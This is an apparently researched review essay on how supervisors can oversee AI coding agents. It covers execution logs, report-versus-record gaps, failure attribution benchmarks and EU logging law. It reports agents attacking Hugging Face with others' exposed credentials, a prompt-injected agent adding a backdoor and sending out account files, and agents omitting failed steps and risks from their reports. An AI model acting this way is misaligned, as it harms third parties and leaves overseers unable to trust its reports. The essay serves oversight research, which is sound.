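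California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public. These are claims in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them.

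Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what staff had seen as well as what the company had recorded. The alert of 27 June and the reported emails to executives show that some people knew of a risk, but not that they expected an attack on another company. The records included the closest precedent, from 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed at the time.

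## How much of an agent's record reaches its supervisor

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in set out to read transcripts. But someone who gives a coding agent an everyday job usually reads its short progress reports, and has little reason to open the full record unless the agent reports a problem. Recent studies have measured how much of the record these reports convey and how well software can find a fault in the rest.

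### Event logs and the semantic gap

Software teams log what agents do at two levels. Application tools such as Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog record each call to the language model and its cost, as well as each tool the agent uses. Security tools such as Falco and Tracee record operating system activity, including which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make.

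Even together, the application log and the system log may not show why something happened. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this the semantic gap. Their example is an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but reads a malicious web page and adds a backdoor to the program. The application log shows that the agent ran a script successfully, and the system log shows that a program wrote to a file. Both entries are accurate, but they would look the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

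AgentSight is designed to connect each system event with the instruction behind it. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core. One of these programs copies the agent's conversation with the language model in unencrypted form, and another records system events. AgentSight matches the two streams using three clues: whether the agent started the program that acted, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the model, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the event.

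Suppose the model's response contains a command to delete a folder, and 120 milliseconds later a program started by the agent deletes it. The folder's name, the timing and the program's origin all link the deletion to the command. If the agent instead schedules a script to run overnight, the deletion happens hours later and the computer's scheduler starts the script. Only the folder's name still links the deletion to the model's response, and other programs may use the same folder. Zheng and colleagues' claim that these clues establish causes definitively is therefore too strong for delayed actions.

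In one test, an agent followed a software project's instructions to a web page with a hidden command and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model, given those 37, flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. This is a useful demonstration, but the researchers planted the attack themselves and did not report how many attacks the system misses or how many false alarms it raises. They report that AgentSight adds less than 3 percent to running time, but this is an average of three tasks, two of which slowed by more (3.4 and 4.9 percent).

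### The same questions asked of reports and records

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from a coding agent's reports compared with its full record. The test, CTXGAP, used 37 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent received the same four instructions: investigate without changing anything, write a fix, run the tests and report, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers took a measurement after each instruction.

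For each measurement, a language model picked out facts from the execution record, such as a failed command or a known risk, and wrote questions about them with reference answers. The same model then tried to answer each question from different parts of the record, without seeing the reference answer. A separate run of the model gave each answer full, half or no credit. The researchers discarded 56 questions that the task description answered or that the full record did not help to answer, leaving 4,799.

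| What the reader received | Average length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The execution record without the agent's private reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| The full execution record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between all the reports and the full record is 40.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37.3 to 43.8. When the researchers asked the agent the questions directly, it scored 93.6 percent. The agent could therefore have supplied most of the missing facts, but only to a supervisor who knew what to ask.

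Reading everything visible in the terminal closes about half the gap, leaving a gap of 19.1 points. The terminal may shorten or hide long outputs, and it does not show all of the agent's reasoning. Adding the rest of the record except the private reasoning recovers 15.4 of those points, and the reasoning recovers the other 3.7. Complete outputs therefore seem more useful than private reasoning for questions like these, although reasoning may matter more for judging an agent's motives.

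At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a person would need about four minutes to read the reports, 17 minutes for the terminal and almost two hours for the full record. A supervisor with several agents could not read the full record after every instruction.

The gap persisted on the 30 of 37 problems that hidden tests confirmed the agent had fixed. At the end of those tasks, reports scored 34.8 points lower than full records, even though the agent had just been asked to describe the remaining risks. Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that the supervisor has been well informed.

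### What the reports left out

Two people examined a sample of 195 facts that the reader could not recover from the reports. In separate estimates, they attributed 55 and 59 percent of the gap to things the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the question, and 42 and 34 percent to things the reports did not mention. The estimates are uncertain enough that insufficient detail may not have caused most of the gap.

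In one task, the agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites. It found that, with some custom user accounts, a user who changed their password and then visited the site from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. Its reports did not explain this condition, which could matter to anyone deciding whether to accept the fix.

In another task, the agent temporarily undid its changes to compare test results with and without them. A command failed before the tests began, and the agent restored its changes from a backup and tried again. It reported the eventual results but not the failed attempt. This omission is less serious because the agent recovered, though a supervisor might still want to know that it had briefly removed its work.

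To check whether the missing facts mattered, Xu and colleagues had two language models label a sample of questions by their usefulness to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models labeled useful, the gap was 36.1 points. The reports therefore probably left out more than trivia, but no human supervisors judged which questions were useful.

Reports can improve without getting longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores rose by about 8 points. In another experiment, mentioning a missing event made no detectable difference to scores, but adding evidence from the record raised them by about 19 points over the mention alone. The researchers had used the reference answers to find that evidence, so an agent writing its own reports would probably raise scores by less.

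### The limits of a model as reader

In the main experiment, HY4-preview picked out the facts, wrote the questions and answers, read the material and did much of the grading. A bias in the model could therefore affect every stage, for instance by favouring exact file names that a supervisor would not need. Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same agent runs with a different model, DeepSeek, in all these roles and found a similar gap of 39.8 points. Human graders also scored a sample of answers much as the model had. These checks make it unlikely that one model's biases explain the result, but both models may favour questions with precise, checkable answers.

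A model also processes everything it receives, whereas a person may skim or stop reading. But an experienced programmer might infer something the model missed. The experiment therefore measures what a reader could recover from the text, which may differ from what a supervisor would learn.

The questions also specified what the model should look for. A supervisor reading the full record would have to notice the password problem without being asked about it. The 92.7 percent score is therefore a poor measure of how often a supervisor would find an unexpected problem.

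The 37 tasks were not a random sample and included relatively few difficult ones. Across all 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points. The researchers also found gaps of 39 to 49 points with three programs for running the agent, so the problem is not limited to one of them.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Other researchers give software a complete record of a failed run and ask it where the failure began. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In each run, experts labelled the decisive error, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. Suppose one agent misreads a price at step 12, another uses the wrong price in a calculation at step 20, and a third reports the wrong total at step 30. The correct answer is step 12, although the failure only becomes visible at step 30.

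The benchmark's original paper reported finding the exact step in about 26 percent of the 126 runs by automatically designed teams and 9 percent of the 58 runs by a hand-designed team. GraphTracer, a method from 2025, reached about 44 and 28 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) reported 50.0 and 32.8 percent. Its method traces the wrong result back through the steps that supplied its information, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and selects up to four suspect steps. A language model then judges which correction would have saved the run.

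They describe these as the best results so far. On the hand-designed team's runs, the improvement over the previous best method is 3.45 points, or two more runs out of 58, which could easily be due to chance. Their main results use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they may underestimate what current models could do. The three newer models they tried did worse, but they did not test the strongest ones available.

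Knowing roughly where an error occurred can still be useful. According to *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that examines one step at a time found the exact step of the error in 22 to 27 percent of Who&When runs, but came within three steps in about 60 percent. A supervisor could then check seven steps instead of a hundred, but in the other 40 percent or so of cases the error would be outside those seven.

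TRAIL, another benchmark, requires both the location and the type of each error. Here too, breaking up the record works better than giving a model all of it at once. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a method that examines a record piece by piece got both right 61.6% of the time on general research tasks and 63.8% on programming tasks. Newer models that received the whole record did no better than the models originally tested, some of which could not fit the programming records into their input.

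*CodeTracer* (2026) similarly organises a coding agent's record as a tree, so that a model can look at an overview before opening the details. This worked considerably better than giving the model raw logs. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, only about 40 percent of the steps it flagged were relevant to the failure, and it found about 55 percent of the relevant steps. A supervisor using it would have to discard many wrong suggestions and could still miss the cause.

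### Scores that depend on the labels

High scores on such tests do not always reflect an understanding of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents that often failed by giving up. By convention, the label for such a failure goes near the end of the run, so a rule that always named the last step, whatever the run contained, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that the researchers could confirm by replaying the run, and on those the rule did little better than chance. The researchers recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule from any method's score. They find that several published methods still clearly outperform such rules on other data.

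Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs that its creators made by inserting an error into successful ones. They kept a run only if the error changed the outcome, so they know what caused the failure. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than errors that agents make on their own.

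In these benchmarks, the reader also knows that the run failed, which a supervisor may not. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether their customer service runs had succeeded, it labeled 99 percent of them failures and could not rank them better than chance. Given one failed and one successful run, a method based on the agent's internal activations would pick the failed one about 79 percent of the time, or 62 percent if the failure produced no tool error. The researchers suggest using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

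### Searching large collections of transcripts

A supervisor with thousands of transcripts has to decide which ones to open. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to summarise transcripts, search them for behaviour the user describes in ordinary words, and group similar results. A supervisor could search for runs in which an agent changed a test to make it pass, then read the passages the tool found.

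The benchmark scores measure software working alone, so they cannot show whether people with such tools find problems faster or more often. The earlier study of people checking a computer-using agent is more relevant. Its improved display made them faster but not meaningfully more accurate. METR's investigators saved time with AI analysts but had to deal with the analysts' mistakes. So there is better evidence that these tools save time than that they improve people's judgement. A search also finds only what someone thinks to look for, although grouping may bring up something unexpected.

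### Combining the log with a person's account

Some of what a supervisor needs may never enter the log. At a shift handover, for example, the person leaving may know what a patient asked for or which approach has already failed. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could combine this knowledge with telemetry.

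Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients. After ten minutes they had to stop and write a report for whoever would take over. The telemetry recorded their movements and the items they picked up, but not what the patients said. The researchers' software turned the reports and the telemetry into lists of facts, marked where they agreed or conflicted, removed facts that later events had made obsolete, and had a language model write a new report.

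The researchers compared each report with the true state of the game. They estimated how much searching the report would save the next player and how much effort its errors would waste, both in the same artificial units. Students' reports saved a median of 159 units and wasted 136. Reports that combined telemetry with the students' accounts saved 549 and wasted 46. Reports from telemetry alone had a median waste of zero but saved significantly less than the combined ones. The students' accounts therefore filled important gaps in the telemetry but also introduced mistakes that the software could not check.

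Giving both sources directly to the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, saved about as much searching but wasted 180 units because the model repeated the students' mistakes and added its own. With a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, this direct method did at least as well as the more elaborate one. Software that compares the sources explicitly still lets people inspect the conflicts it finds, but the experiment no longer shows that it produces better reports.

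The results also favour the combined reports because the researchers deliberately hid the patients' requests from the telemetry. No second player used any of the reports, so the savings are calculated rather than observed. The scores did not include practical advice, which made up about 35 percent of the students' reports on average. One student, for instance, advised concentrating on one patient at a time. A supervisor taking over from a colleague might value such advice as much as the facts.

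### Logging, oversight and accountability

The European Union's AI Act treats recording and understanding as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

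Both articles cover only systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, so they will not apply to many coding agents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

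CTXGAP illustrates why the law needs both articles. A company could keep a log as complete as the study's execution records while its overseers saw only something like the agent's reports. The log would help an investigator, but the overseers would lack many facts they might need to decide whether to stop the system.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a good record is not enough to make anyone accountable. Somebody must also be able to question an action, judge it and require a correction. For example, if a booking agent cancels the wrong passenger's trip, its operator may have a complete record of the mistake while the passenger has not been notified and cannot challenge the cancellation.

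Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only six clearly described where a person or rule could stop an action, four described an independent check of the result, two described how to repair a mistake, and one described how to challenge a decision. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described systems in detail, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The counts therefore show only what outsiders can verify, not how many agents lack these protections.

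Asking people to approve every step would be a poor remedy, because they might start approving steps without reading them. Shi and DiFranzo recommend placing checks before actions that are important and hard to reverse, such as making a payment or sending a message. For the booking agent, this would mean showing someone the passenger's name on screen beside the original request and asking them to confirm the name before the cancellation.
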